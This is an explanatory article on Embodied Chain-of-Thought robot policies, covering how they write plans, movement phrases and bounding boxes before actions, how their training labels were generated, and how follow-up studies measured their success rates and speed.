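# Embodied Chain-of-Thought (ECoT): robot policies that reason in text before acting

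## What the policy writes before each action and how it learns to

Embodied Chain-of-Thought (ECoT) is a method for training robot policies that write a short text before every action. A policy is a learned program that maps what a robot sees, and its instruction, to its next action. Most policies output a motor command directly from the camera image. An ECoT policy first writes a plan, its current step in that plan, the direction the arm should move, and the positions of the gripper and objects in the image, then outputs the command. In the basic form of the method, it writes the whole text again from a new image before the next action.

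Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced ECoT in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The six authors, from UC Berkeley, the University of Warsaw and Stanford, posted a first version in July 2024, presented the work at the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) that November, and revised the paper in March 2025. They trained on Bridge V2, a dataset of about 60,000 demonstrations on a small robot arm, the WidowX. They used software to add text describing each moment of these demonstrations, and collected no new ones. They reported a success rate 28 percentage points higher than that of a comparable policy without the text.

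### The model underneath

An ECoT policy starts as a vision-language model (VLM), which is trained on images and text and answers in text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) showed in *RT-2* that such a model can control a robot if it is trained further on demonstrations in which the correct answer is a motor command written as tokens. They called the result a vision-language-action model (VLA). Knowledge of objects and words from the web carries over to the robot, but they found that its physical skills stayed within what the robot data contained.

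ECoT takes its design from OpenVLA, an open VLA with 7 billion parameters from June 2024. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a model with three parts, all inherited from an existing VLM, Prismatic-7B. A vision encoder turns patches of the camera image into lists of numbers. It combines the older encoders SigLIP, which contributes more information about what things are, and DINOv2, which contributes more about where they are. A small network, the projector, converts those lists into input for the language model. The language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, takes the converted patches and the instruction and produces the output tokens.

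An OpenVLA action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its orientation, and one for opening or closing it. Each number becomes one token. For each of the seven, the OpenVLA team divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins, so that a few extreme movements would not make the bins coarse. With an invented range of −0.03 to 0.03 for leftward movement per step, each bin would be 0.06/256 wide, about 0.00023, and a step of 0.0125 to the left would fall in bin 181, counting from zero. Llama's vocabulary has only 100 spare tokens, so the team overwrote its 256 least-used tokens.

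Training then works as it does for any language model. The model predicts the next token, and the loss measures how much probability it gave to the correct one. OpenVLA's loss counts only the action tokens, so its 27 passes over the data never train it to write sentences.

### Why a prompt is not enough

The idea of writing out reasoning before answering comes from language models. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples into the prompt, each with its intermediate steps written before the answer. In a typical example, a man has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The steps are 2 × 3 = 6 and 5 + 6 = 11, followed by the answer, 11. With eight such examples, a model with 540 billion parameters reached the best accuracy at the time on a benchmark of school math problems.

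"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" includes two control experiments that bear on ECoT. When the model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning steps, it did about as well as with no steps. The same happened when it wrote the steps after the answer. So the gain seemed to require real content written before the answer, and ECoT likewise writes its reasoning before the action.

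They also found that the technique helped only models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than without it. That threshold describes prompting in 2022 and may not hold for all small models, but OpenVLA's language model is small and dates from the same period. Robot training makes the problem worse. Zawalski and colleagues blame the simplicity of a VLA's training examples, which pair an image and an instruction with an action and contain no reasoning steps to imitate. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) make a more general point in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, a follow-up that shares several authors with the original. They say that prompting alone usually cannot get a VLA to produce robot reasoning, so the model has to be trained to do it.

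A second difficulty is that ordinary chain-of-thought is about meanings. "First pick up the carrot, then put it in the bowl" is sound reasoning wherever the carrot lies, but the policy needs the carrot's location to move the arm. The reasoning is called "embodied" because part of the text has to describe the current image and the particular arm being controlled.

ECoT combines a plan and a movement phrase, each used in an earlier system, with positions in the image. Brohan and colleagues trained a variant of RT-2 for a few hundred extra steps to write a one-line plan before its action, so that "I'm hungry" led to a plan to pick up a chocolate bar. In *RT-H*, Belkhale, Ding and colleagues (2024) had their model predict a movement phrase such as "move arm forward" and then an action to match it.

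### One chain, field by field

Before each action, the policy writes a reasoning chain with fixed fields in a fixed order. Early in the task "put the carrot in the red bowl", the chain could look like the example below. The wording and numbers are illustrative, and the numbers in brackets are in pixels.

```
TASK:    Put the carrot in the red bowl.
PLAN:    Move to the carrot. Grasp the carrot. Lift the carrot.
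         Move to the red bowl. Release the carrot.
SUBTASK: The gripper has not reached the carrot yet.
         Move to the carrot.
MOVE:    The carrot is to the left of the gripper and below it.
         Move left down.
GRIPPER: [128, 70]
OBJECTS: carrot [62, 118, 104, 142],
         red bowl [140, 110, 196, 160]
ACTION:  138 181 85 128 128 128 255
```

On the project page for *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the team describe the first three fields as getting the model to "think carefully" and the next three as getting it to "look carefully". A language model conditions each token on the tokens before it, so the movement can depend on the written subtask. The boxes come after the plan, so the policy can rely only on the image itself when it writes the plan.

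TASK restates the instruction. This adds little when the instruction names a carrot and a red bowl, but with "put the edible object in the bowl", one of the team's test instructions, the policy can use the field to identify the edible object. PLAN lists the steps for the whole job. SUBTASK gives the current step, with a short reason. In a successful run, the plan can stay much the same throughout, but the subtask has to change at the right moments, such as when the gripper closes on the carrot.

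Gemini 1.0, Google's language model at the time, generated the training labels for these fields from text. First, a Prismatic VLM, from the same family as OpenVLA's backbone, described the objects in the scene and their arrangement. Gemini then received that description, the instruction and the list of the arm's movements, and wrote the plan, the subtask for each time step, and the reasons for the subtask and the movement.

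MOVE gives Gemini's reason for the arm's next motion, followed by a movement primitive, which is a short phrase describing that motion. The team computed the phrase without a language model, by comparing the arm's recorded position at a given step with its position four steps later. Only displacements above a threshold of 0.03 count, so a displacement of 0.05 to the left, 0.04 down and 0.01 forward gets the label "move left down".

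The same procedure covers six quantities: forward or backward movement, left or right movement, up or down movement, tilt, rotation, and the opening of the gripper. Each can change in either direction or stay the same, which gives 3^6 = 729 possible labels, but only 54 are common, so the policy usually chooses from a small set when it fills in this field. The labels are also coarse, so the action tokens have to supply the missing detail. For example, displacements of 0.05 and 0.10 to the left can get the same label, and a slow final approach that stays under 0.03 in every direction gets a label with no direction at all.

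Belkhale and colleagues had already extracted movement phrases this way. They avoided human labelling because labellers often misplaced the transition between motions or misjudged the direction of movement due to the camera angle. They also note that finer phrases give the model more information about the action but are harder to predict. Their vocabulary had more than 2,500 phrases, partly because their robot had a moving base as well as an arm.

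GRIPPER gives the pixel at which the gripper appears in the image. The arm's record contains the gripper's position in space, and to turn that into a pixel one has to know where the camera stood, which varies across Bridge V2. So the team worked it out from the images. OWLv2, a model that finds objects from a verbal description, and SAM, a model that traces an object's outline, located the gripper in the frames of a demonstration. Each detection pairs a pixel (u, v) with a known position (x, y, z). From enough such pairs one can fit a camera projection, a matrix P with three rows and four columns, such that

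u = (P₁ · X) / (P₃ · X) and v = (P₂ · X) / (P₃ · X), where X = (x, y, z, 1)

and P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the rows of P. Once P is known, the recorded positions give a pixel for every frame, including those in which the detector missed the gripper or mistook something else for it.

OBJECTS lists the things in view, each with a bounding box, an enclosing rectangle given as the pixel coordinates of two opposite corners. These labels came from Grounding DINO, a detector that finds the objects in an image that a given text mentions. The team kept a detection only if the detector's confidence exceeded 0.3 for the box and 0.2 for the match between box and phrase. These lenient thresholds let in some wrong boxes, but stricter ones would have lost objects that the robot has to find.

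The seven action tokens come last, in exactly OpenVLA's format. In the example, they agree with the movement phrase. If the arm moves 0.05 to the left evenly over four steps, it moves 0.0125 per step, which is bin 181 under the invented range above. The downward motion of 0.01 per step is bin 85, and the slight forward drift, which the phrase leaves out, is bin 138. The three values of 128 mean no rotation, and 255 leaves the gripper open.

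### The training objective

Nothing about the model's architecture changes. As Chen and colleagues restate the recipe, one converts the reasoning text to tokens, puts them in front of the action tokens, and trains the model to predict the next token throughout. Where OpenVLA's loss covers the action alone, the loss now covers the text as well. Writing *o* for the image, *l* for the instruction, *r* for the reasoning chain and *a* for the action, the model learns

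p(r, a | o, l) = p(r | o, l) × p(a | r, o, l)

The first factor is the probability of the text given the image and instruction. The second is the probability of the action given the text, image and instruction. Each factor is a product over tokens, so maximizing the whole product is the same as minimizing the usual next-token loss. RT-H has the same equation with a movement phrase in place of *r*, but Belkhale and colleagues queried their model twice, once for the phrase and once for the action, while an ECoT policy generates the text and the action in one continuous output.

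The equation also shows how a bad chain can lead to a bad action. During training, the policy always predicts the action from the labeled chain, but on the robot it uses the chain it has just written. If it has put the carrot's box around a red pepper, it chooses its action with that mistake in its input. In principle, one could average over many possible chains, weighting each by its probability, but the policy writes only one, and even that slows the robot considerably.

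The second factor still contains the image and the instruction, so a model could reach a low loss by predicting the action from these and making little use of the reasoning text, much as OpenVLA does without any reasoning text. Training makes the text and the action likely to agree, because they agree in the labels, but it does not guarantee that the text produced the action.

### Reasons written afterwards

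The pipeline labelled more than 2.5 million transitions (single time steps of a demonstration) in seven days, or about four per second. Human annotators could not come close to that rate at any reasonable cost. The labels are public as Embodied-CoT's *embodied_features_bridge*, a single 1.4-gigabyte file under the permissive MIT licence.

Some of the labels can be checked against the data. Movement phrases are calculated from the arm's recorded motion, and boxes and gripper positions can be compared with the image. The reasons can't be checked this way, because the demonstrations record what the arm did but not why. Gemini wrote the reasons after receiving the finished sequence of movements. When a label states that the arm moves left because the carrot is on the left, Gemini already knew that the arm moved left and how the demonstration went on, and it supplied an explanation that fitted.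 The reasons are therefore reconstructions, often sensible ones, rather than a record of anyone's thinking, and a policy trained on them learns to write similarly sensible explanations.

Some of the reconstructions are also wrong. *EMMA-X* (Sun, Hong and colleagues, 2024), which presents a competing policy built on the same dataset, reports that Gemini frequently hallucinated because it labelled the subtasks without seeing the images. In one example, the robot has already begun to grasp the cover of a pot while the label still reads "Move to silver pot cover", which conflicts with the reasoning that follows it. This kind of error occurs at the change from one subtask to the next, where the SUBTASK field is most useful.

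To fix this, they showed Gemini the images, but when a newer version, Gemini 1.5 Pro, labeled frames one at a time, the labels were still noisy, probably because it lacked context. So they first cut each demonstration into segments, starting a new one wherever the gripper opened or closed or a clustering algorithm found a change in the motion. They then gave Gemini the image sequence for each segment. In the pot example, this produced the right subtask, "Grasping the pot cover". However, Gemini still wrote the explanations for these subtasks after the demonstration was over.

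## How much the written reasoning improves generalization

Zawalski and colleagues tested whether training on these labels, errors included, makes a real robot more successful. They used a WidowX arm, as in the Bridge V2 demonstrations, and gave each policy only a single camera image and a written instruction. They ran 314 trials per policy, half with a camera view like those in the training data and half with an unfamiliar one. They used the same physical setups for all policies, so none had an advantage from camera angle, lighting or background. The figures below come from the March 2025 revision of their paper.

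The trials cover 14 tasks. Four are familiar from the training data, such as putting a carrot on a plate. Three depend on spatial relations, such as putting a mushroom in the left, right or middle container. Four involve unseen objects, including a screwdriver and a watermelon. The last three use unseen instructions that need some interpretation, such as "put the edible object in the bowl".

| Policy | Parameters | Text before each action | Familiar view | Unfamiliar view |
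|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECoT | 7 billion | Full reasoning chain | 66% | 64% |
| Naive CoT | 7 billion | Subtask reasoning only | 48% | 48% |
| OpenVLA, trained on Bridge V2 only | 7 billion | None | 44% | 30% |
| RT-2-X | 55 billion | None | 47% | 48% |
| Octo | 93 million | None | 21% | 16% |

The reported 28% improvement of ECoT over OpenVLA is the average of a 22-percentage-point gap in the familiar view and a 34-point gap in the unfamiliar one. The average success rate rose from 37% to 65%, a relative gain of about 76%.

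### What the comparisons isolate

OpenVLA is the closest control for ECoT. Both policies start from the same vision-language model and learn from the same robot demonstrations, but only ECoT also learns to write reasoning. The difference in their performance therefore measures the effect of the reasoning, including any gain from training on the text.

The ECoT abstract says the method improves on OpenVLA, "the current strongest open-source VLA policy". But the team compared ECoT with a version of OpenVLA trained only on Bridge V2, whereas the released model was trained on 27 robot datasets, with Bridge V2 making up 13% of the mix. In *OpenVLA*'s tests on eight WidowX tasks, the released model succeeded in 76% of trials and a Bridge-only version in 46%. A Bridge-only version is the right control for measuring what reasoning adds, but beating it doesn't show that ECoT beats the released model.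 Comparing the released model's 76% with ECoT's 64% doesn't settle the question either, because the two sets of tests used different tasks.

Naive CoT is a version of ECoT that reasons only about subtasks and writes no movements, gripper position or boxes. It tests whether the text has to refer to the image and the arm. In the familiar view, naive CoT beat OpenVLA by 4 points, which could easily be chance. In the unfamiliar view it beat OpenVLA by 18 points, so reasoning about subtasks alone seems to help. The full chain added another 18 points in the familiar view and 16 in the unfamiliar view. Since naive CoT leaves out all the embodied fields, the comparison can't show which of them matters. A later simulation study, *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), tested fields one at a time and found that movement phrases helped, while plans, subtasks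 or boxes alone did not.

RT-2-X, a closed model from Google, has nearly eight times as many parameters as ECoT. It was trained on ten more robot datasets, mixed with image and text data from the web. ECoT still beat it by 19 and 16 points, which suggests that adding reasoning can help more than adding parameters and data. However, RT-2-X's scores on this robot may understate what a model of its size can do, because its training data had a flaw. The OpenVLA team found that every Bridge V2 demonstration began with an action of all zeros, and that a model trained on these tended to freeze. They removed those steps before training OpenVLA, but RT-2-X had been trained on the uncleaned data. In their own tests, they had to use RT-2-X's second most likely action, which helped a lot, though they thought retraining would have worked better.

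Octo is a small policy trained from scratch on robot data, without a pretrained vision-language model. Its low scores suggest that these tasks are hard without knowledge from the web, though Octo also differs from the other policies in size and design.

### Which tasks gain

The paper gives a success rate for every task, which lets us calculate the number of successes and group them by type. The table below combines the two camera views. The calculated counts match the published totals to within one percentage point, except for naive CoT in the familiar view, where they give 50% instead of 48%.

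| Task type | Trials per policy | ECoT | Naive CoT | OpenVLA (Bridge V2) | RT-2-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 90 | 80% | 67% | 74% | 73% |
| Spatial relations | 88 | 51% | 47% | 22% | 16% |
| Unseen objects | 80 | 58% | 43% | 24% | 59% |
| Unseen instructions | 56 | 71% | 34% | 21% | 41% |

Reasoning made little difference on familiar tasks, where ECoT led OpenVLA by 6 percentage points. On the other three types of task combined, ECoT succeeded in 58% of trials and OpenVLA in 22%. The average gain of 28 points is lower than the gain on unfamiliar tasks because more than a quarter of the trials were on tasks that OpenVLA already did fairly well.

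The embodied fields also matter more for some tasks than for others. Naive CoT fell 37 points short of the full chain on unseen instructions but came within 4 points of it on spatial relations, where writing out the subtask may be most of what the policy needs. For "put the edible object in the bowl", ECoT raised OpenVLA's success rate from 25% to 88% in the familiar view and from 13% to 100% in the unfamiliar one. Naive CoT scored 25% in both views, probably because working out which object is edible doesn't help much unless the policy also locates it in the image.

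RT-2-X did as well as ECoT only on tasks with unseen objects. At simply picking up a screwdriver, hammer, measuring tape, detergent or watermelon, RT-2-X succeeded in 80% of trials in each view and ECoT in 50%. RT-2-X's web data may have helped it recognize these objects. ECoT did better at moving a familiar object to an unseen one. It moved the mushroom to the measuring tape or the detergent in 19 of 20 trials, compared with 1 of 20 for OpenVLA.

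ECoT's clearest failure was on "put mushroom in tall cup". In the familiar view, it succeeded in only 30% of trials, compared with 80% for OpenVLA and 70% for naive CoT. This was the only unfamiliar task, in either view, on which ECoT did worse than OpenVLA. One published reasoning chain, for a mushroom and a white cup, suggests a possible cause. The policy wrote that the cup was below the arm and that it should move down, and a human observer corrected it by saying that the cup was in front of the gripper. Bounding boxes and gripper positions are 2D image coordinates, so they give little direct information about height or depth. One faulty chain can't establish that this caused the other failures.

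### How firm the numbers are

Each total in the first table has a standard error of about 4 points, which is roughly how much it would typically change if the team repeated the trials. The difference between two totals has a standard error of about 5.5 points. ECoT's lead over OpenVLA is four times that standard error in the familiar view and six times in the unfamiliar one, and its leads over naive CoT and RT-2-X are about three times. Chance is unlikely to explain any of these leads.

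Results on single tasks are much less certain. Each is based on 8 to 18 trials per view, and with eight trials one extra success moves the rate by 12.5 points. The "edible object" result is more convincing than most because it appeared in both views. The tall cup result did not appear in the unfamiliar view, where OpenVLA succeeded in 20% of trials and ECoT in 30%.

The standard errors also don't account for the choice of tasks. ECoT's developers chose these 14, and a different 14 might have shown a larger or smaller gap. A later test by Chen and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the developers, is somewhat reassuring because ECoT beat the same model without reasoning by 27 points on a partly different set of tasks. But that test used the same type of arm and the same reasoning labels. Neither set of trials shows how much reasoning helps a robot with two arms, several cameras or a different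 body.

### Changing the recipe

The team also tested three variants of ECoT on 106 trials each. The results table lists all three under the unfamiliar view, although the text in one place puts the co-training test in the familiar view. On the same trials, OpenVLA scored 29%, RT-2-X 46% and Octo 14%.

| Version of ECoT | All 106 trials | Unseen instructions (28 trials) | Other tasks (78 trials) |
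|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 69% | 79% | 65% |
| Frozen boxes | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Co-trained with vision-language data | 56% | 46% | 59% |
| Fine-tuned from released OpenVLA | 54% | 25% | 64% |

The frozen-box version writes the object boxes right after the plan, so that the robot can reuse them for several steps and save time. It also predicts the gripper's next four positions as well as the current one. It scored 9 points below the base version, but with 106 trials per version, the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, either change could have caused it, since the team tested them together.

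The other two variants use this modified structure, so 60% is the fairer figure to compare them with. For the co-trained version, the team mixed robot data with the vision-language data behind the original Prismatic model, in a ratio of three to one, to preserve abilities that robot training erases, such as answering questions in conversation. The model kept those abilities, but its 56% success rate shows no gain in robot control. It did recognize celebrities better, though the team present the evidence as an anecdote. When asked to bring a Coke can to Taylor Swift, it succeeded in all four trials, and base ECoT in none.

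The team made the fine-tuned version by continuing to train the released OpenVLA on its original mix of 27 datasets, with the annotated Bridge V2 replacing the plain one. They report that after 20,000 training steps it "nearly matches" the original ECoT, which took 80,000. The totals don't support this, because the fine-tuned version's 54% is 15 points below the original's 69%, a gap of more than two standard errors. The gap between the fine-tuned and frozen-box versions is 6 points, which could be due to chance.

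Almost all of the fine-tuned model's shortfall against the base version came from tasks with unseen instructions. It succeeded on 7 of those 28 trials, compared with 22 for the base version and 16 for the frozen-box version. On the other 78 trials, it succeeded 50 times and the base version 51. Nobody planned this split in advance, so the result calls for some caution, but reasoning had helped most on the same type of task. Only about 13% of the fine-tuning data contained reasoning. If the batches were the same size, the model saw about one-thirtieth as many annotated examples as base ECoT, which may have been too few.

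The team put the reduction in compute at a factor of four, or thirty if one accepts their impression that the model already performed comparably after 2,500 steps. They give no success rate at 2,500 steps, and both figures leave out the 21,500 GPU-hours used to train the released OpenVLA. They also did not run the released OpenVLA without reasoning on these trials, so it is unclear whether adding reasoning improved this stronger model at all.

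### Reasoning about other robots

The fine-tuned model had learned to control many kinds of robot, but all its reasoning examples came from the WidowX. Zawalski and colleagues gave it images of other robots and started its output with "TASK:", which opens a reasoning chain. The model completed the chain, including positions for the gripper and objects, although the arms, scenes and camera positions differed greatly from those in the annotated data. The researchers suggest that the underlying vision-language model already had general notions of objects, positions and movement, which let it apply the reasoning format to other robots.

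The printed reasoning chains are mostly plausible but contain some mistakes. In one, the task field reads "Move to the banana", but the plan also includes grasping the banana and putting it on a plate.

Zawalski and colleagues write on the project page that the policy generalizes "its reasoning capabilities" to other robots. Their examples support this claim as far as writing reasoning chains goes. But they could not run the other robots in the real world, so they have no success rates to show that the chains led to better actions. They looked instead at the predicted gripper positions, which they call an imperfect proxy for what the robot would do.

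The researchers tested the model in SIMPLER, a simulator built to imitate real robot test setups, on tasks for a Google robot. The model wrote more faulty reasoning chains than it did for real images of the same robot, and it performed no better than OpenVLA without reasoning. They attribute this to the difference between simulated and real images. That may be right, but this was the only test of whether the transferred reasoning improves control, and it showed no benefit.

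## The cost in speed, and whether the text must be written at all

ECoT slows a robot down because the policy has to write about 350 tokens per action, one at a time, while OpenVLA writes only 7. On an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card, Chen and colleagues found that a policy without reasoning chose 3 to 4 actions per second, while an ECoT policy of the same design chose 0.3 to 0.5. They raised ECoT's speed to between 1 and 1.2 actions per second by compiling the model to calculate in 8-bit numbers and running it on an H100, a much more expensive data-center processor.

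On the cheaper card, the robot acts on an image that is two or three seconds old. This delay hardly matters while a carrot lies still on a table, but if the carrot slips out of the gripper, the policy can't respond until it has finished its current chain of reasoning.

### Writing less, or writing in parallel

These policies run on a transformer, which reads existing text much faster than it writes new text because it can process all the existing tokens in parallel. Zawalski and colleagues used this to speed up the policy in two ways. In one version, the policy writes the high-level text, such as the plan and the subtask, only every fifth step and rereads it in between, which made it 24% faster. In the other, two copies of the policy run side by side. One keeps updating the high-level text, while the other uses the latest version of that text to write the remaining fields and the action.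 This method was 40% faster but needed twice the computing power.

Neither shortcut seemed to lower the success rate. The five-step hold succeeded in 72% of trials and the two copies in 65%, compared with 63% for writing everything at every step. But the comparison covers only 25 trials on three tasks, too few to reliably detect even a 15-point drop. The team used the five-step hold for their main tests, so the 2024 success rates are for a policy that reuses some of its text.

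Object boxes take up a large share of the tokens. The frozen-box version also reuses them for several steps, which made the policy 30 to 50% faster but may have lowered its success rate.

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, found a larger saving that needs no retraining. They measured how much of the text changes between steps in 1,110 Bridge V2 episodes, and for the plan the average was only 8.4%. In ordinary ECoT, each field has to wait for the fields before it. Fast ECoT removes the wait by giving each field the previous step's version of that earlier text. With *o* for the image, *l* for the instruction and rᵢ for field number *i*, the difference at time *t* is:

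ECoT: rᵢ(t) ~ p(rᵢ | o(t), l, r₁(t), …, rᵢ₋₁(t))

Fast ECoT: rᵢ(t) ~ p(rᵢ | o(t), l, r₁(t−1), …, rᵢ₋₁(t−1))

In the second line, nothing after the bar depends on text from the current step, so the model can generate all the fields and the action in parallel. Some fields have fewer than 20 tokens and the object list can have more than 120, so a scheduler starts new work whenever a short field finishes. An asynchronous version also sends the action to the robot as soon as its seven tokens are ready, and finishes generating the text in the background.

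The comparison used a Franka arm, both in the real world and in LIBERO, a family of simulated tabletop tasks. All the methods ran on a single RTX 4090.

| Method | LIBERO success | LIBERO time per step | Real-robot success | Real-robot time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECoT | 70.3% | 5.0 s | 64.0% | 5.6 s |
| Five-step hold | 66.5% | 3.5 s | 47.8% | 4.3 s |
| Two processes, one card | 71.0% | 3.7 s | 62.8% | 4.2 s |
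| Lower numerical precision | 75.3% | 2.2 s | 62.2% | 2.4 s |
| Fast ECoT | 80.0% | 2.2 s | 63.3% | 2.5 s |
| Fast ECoT, asynchronous | 77.5% | 0.7 s | 70.0% | 0.7 s |

The five-step hold did much worse here than in 2024. On the real robot, it lowered performance by 16 points over 180 trials, which is unlikely to be chance. The two studies used different robots and tasks, so the hold may still be harmless in some settings, but one can't assume this.

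Asynchronous Fast ECoT was more than seven times as fast as ECoT. Its 6-point lead on the real robot could be chance, but there is no sign that the extra speed hurt its performance there. In LIBERO, most of Fast ECoT's lead came from the suite with the longest tasks, where success rose from 45% to 69%. Duan and colleagues suggest that carrying text over from the previous step smooths out inconsistencies. However, the asynchronous version scored 8 points lower than ordinary Fast ECoT on the suite that varies object layout, where old positions are most likely to mislead.

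If a policy can act well on text written for an earlier image, it may not need to write new text for every action. Chen and colleagues tested whether it needs to write any text at all.

### Why training on reasoning helps

"Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning" considers three explanations for why reasoning in text helps robot policies. Learning to write the text may teach the model to represent useful things internally, such as where the carrot is. The text may also act as a curriculum, since the model can first learn to turn "move left" into a leftward action and later learn the harder step of choosing an action from an image. Or the extra tokens may give the model more computation before it acts.

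Each explanation suggests a way to train a policy that doesn't have to write out its reasoning on the robot. If the benefit comes from the representations the model learns, it could learn to write reasoning in training and skip it when acting. The researchers tried teaching the text first and the actions afterwards (pre-training), mixing the two in separate examples (co-training), and putting the text before the action but randomly omitting some or all of it (reasoning dropout). For the curriculum explanation, they supplied the text as input during training, also with random omissions, but never trained the model to write it (scaffolding). For the computation explanation, they replaced the text with 50 to 350 copies of a meaningless token ("thinking tokens").

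The experiments used MiniVLA, a small VLA with about 1 billion parameters, trained on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks. Each policy attempted every task 50 times in each of three versions of the benchmark: the standard one, one with objects placed over a wider area, and one that also added distracting objects.

| Training variant | Writes reasoning at run time | Standard LIBERO-90 | Average of three versions | Change in average |
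|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ECoT | Yes | 90.8% | 76.6% | +9.2 |
| Reasoning dropout | No | 89.4% | 76.4% | +9.0 |
| Reasoning pre-training | No | 87.1% | 72.8% | +5.4 |
| Scaffolding | No | 84.1% | 70.3% | +2.9 |
| Co-training | No | 84.2% | 69.3% | +1.9 |
| No reasoning | No | 82.0% | 67.4% | – |
| Thinking tokens | No, filler only | 79–80% | 63–64% | −3.8 |

The averages have standard errors of about 0.4 points, so most of these differences are real, at least for this model and benchmark. Scaffolding and dropout differ only in whether the model has to learn to write the text, which accounts for about 6 points. Learning to write the text therefore seems to matter more than having it available as a hint. But it isn't enough on its own, because co-training also includes it and gained very little. Chen and colleagues suspect that a co-trained model learns to reason and to act with largely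 separate parts of the network, but they did not examine the network to check.

The pre-training variant used 100,000 more training steps than the others, but that probably doesn't explain its gain, because some policies did almost as well after half the usual training.

The result with thinking tokens is evidence against the idea that reasoning helps by adding computation, as was the result with rows of dots in Wei and colleagues' language-model experiments. But the test is imperfect, because a model writing real text can build on each result it writes, while identical filler tokens carry no intermediate results forward. The experiment rules out a benefit from extra length alone in this small model, but not a benefit from working in steps.

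### Where writing still helped

On LIBERO-90, the dropout policy did at least as well without writing text as with it. The benchmark is narrow and the text for a given task barely varies, so the model may have learned the information in the text during training.

The results were different on a real WidowX arm. Each policy used a 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA design and ran about 111 trials. Full ECoT succeeded in 77.5% of trials, reasoning pre-training in 69.4%, reasoning dropout in 60.4% and the policy without reasoning in 50.5%. The dropout result came from the released 2024 ECoT policy with its text disabled. That policy could already act without reasoning because many Bridge V2 steps in its training data had no reasoning labels.

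Switching the text off therefore lowered performance by 17 points, nearly three times the standard error of the difference. This is the most direct evidence that writing the text helps a real robot. It doesn't show that a policy has to write text, because deliberate dropout might have prepared the model to act without it better than accidental gaps in the labels did. ECoT's 8-point lead over pre-training is also small enough to be due to chance.

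Without text, the policy more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. When asked to reach for a ketchup bottle, wrench or mallet, ECoT succeeded in 67% of trials, dropout in 22% and pre-training in none. On tasks with a raised target, ECoT succeeded in 58% and dropout in 25%. But when asked to move a mushroom or carrot to the left or right of the other, both text-free variants succeeded every time, while ECoT succeeded in 75% of trials. Bridge V2's instructions often use "left" and "right", so the policies may have learned these words well enough not to need the text.

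Chen and colleagues recommend full ECoT when success matters more than speed, and dropout for a narrow set of tasks or when someone may want to switch the text back on. Pre-training suits more varied tasks and can use reasoning labels that aren't paired with actions, but it takes more training. Both text-free variants run as fast as an ordinary VLA.

The developer RHYu2233 independently reproduced the LIBERO-90 experiment in *Explicit ECoT*, and reports that full ECoT succeeded in 783 of 900 trials (87.0%) after half as many training steps as in the original. A separate run of 140,000 steps reached 85.2%, so shorter training alone may not explain why the reproduction scored lower than the original. Both results are above the published 82.0% for a policy without reasoning, but the developer did not retrain that baseline, and the gain is closer to 5 points than the original 9.

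### Which fields help, and what happens with more data

The LIBERO-90 experiments treated the reasoning text as a single block. In June 2026, researchers from Tsinghua University, Xiaomi Robotics and other institutions examined its parts separately in *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation*. They labelled 978,743 robot trajectories, about 2,600 hours, from five existing datasets, and describe the result as the largest collection of its kind.

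The test of individual fields used Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer VLM with 4 billion parameters, which was trained to write the chosen fields and then action tokens. It was scored on VLABench, a simulated benchmark with unfamiliar objects, textures and instructions. The first row below gives success rates without any reasoning text, and the other rows give changes from those rates in percentage points.

| Fields in the text | No robot pre-training | Pre-trained on Bridge V2 | Pre-trained with dropout |
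|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| Movement | +4.1 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| Point trajectory | +4.8 | +1.4 | +3.0 |
| Goal | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Gripper position | −0.7 | −5.6 | −0.8 |
| Object boxes | −1.4 | −6.1 | −1.0 |
| All fields | +8.2 | +2.5 | +4.0 |

A point trajectory is a list of the pixels that the gripper will pass through next. Like a movement phrase, it describes what the arm is about to do. Only these two fields helped on their own, while goals, plans, subtasks and explanations made little difference. Combining the subtask with the movement and trajectory gained 7.4 points, more than either motion field alone. This fits the weaker 2024 results of naive CoT, which included subtasks but no movement phrases.

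Including boxes and gripper positions in the reasoning lowered performance considerably after pre-training on Bridge V2. The benchmark's labels came from the simulator and were nearly exact, but automatic labels on real video are noisy. Two almost identical frames can have quite different boxes, so the model must learn contradictory answers. Duan and colleagues noticed a related problem in ECoT's object lists, where the same object can be given different names from one frame to the next. Reasoning dropout recovered most of the lost performance, presumably because the model depended less on the noisy text.

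The results also depended on the VLM, and reasoning text seems to help only when the model can write it well. With the full reasoning text, Qwen3-VL-8B's score on VLABench's familiar tasks rose from 24.8% to 40.8%, while the weaker PaliGemma-2-3B's fell from 26.8% to 15.4%.

More labelled data did not solve the problems with writing text before action tokens. Pre-training on Bridge V2 alone raised success on the familiar tasks by 1 point, but adding three more datasets left it 3.6 points lower than with no pre-training. The researchers attribute this decline, which occurred even with reasoning dropout, to errors in the text that carry over into the action tokens. But the added datasets also introduced other robots and scenes, and the experiment had no matching run without text, so it can't separate the two possible causes.

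### Training with text and acting without it

Their alternative, ERVLA, improved as they added the same kind of data. It also uses Qwen3-VL-4B, and about half of its training examples include reasoning text. But a separate network uses the VLM's internal state to produce the motion as continuous numbers, and in the main tests the policy writes no text at run time. In an extra training task, the "choice" branch, the VLM proposes five motions and estimates how far each is from the correct one.

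LIBERO-Plus changes the camera, lighting, wording, layout and other conditions of LIBERO tasks. ERVLA succeeded in 86.9% of trials on this benchmark and ECoT in 24.3%. π0.5, a 2025 model from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 85.5%.

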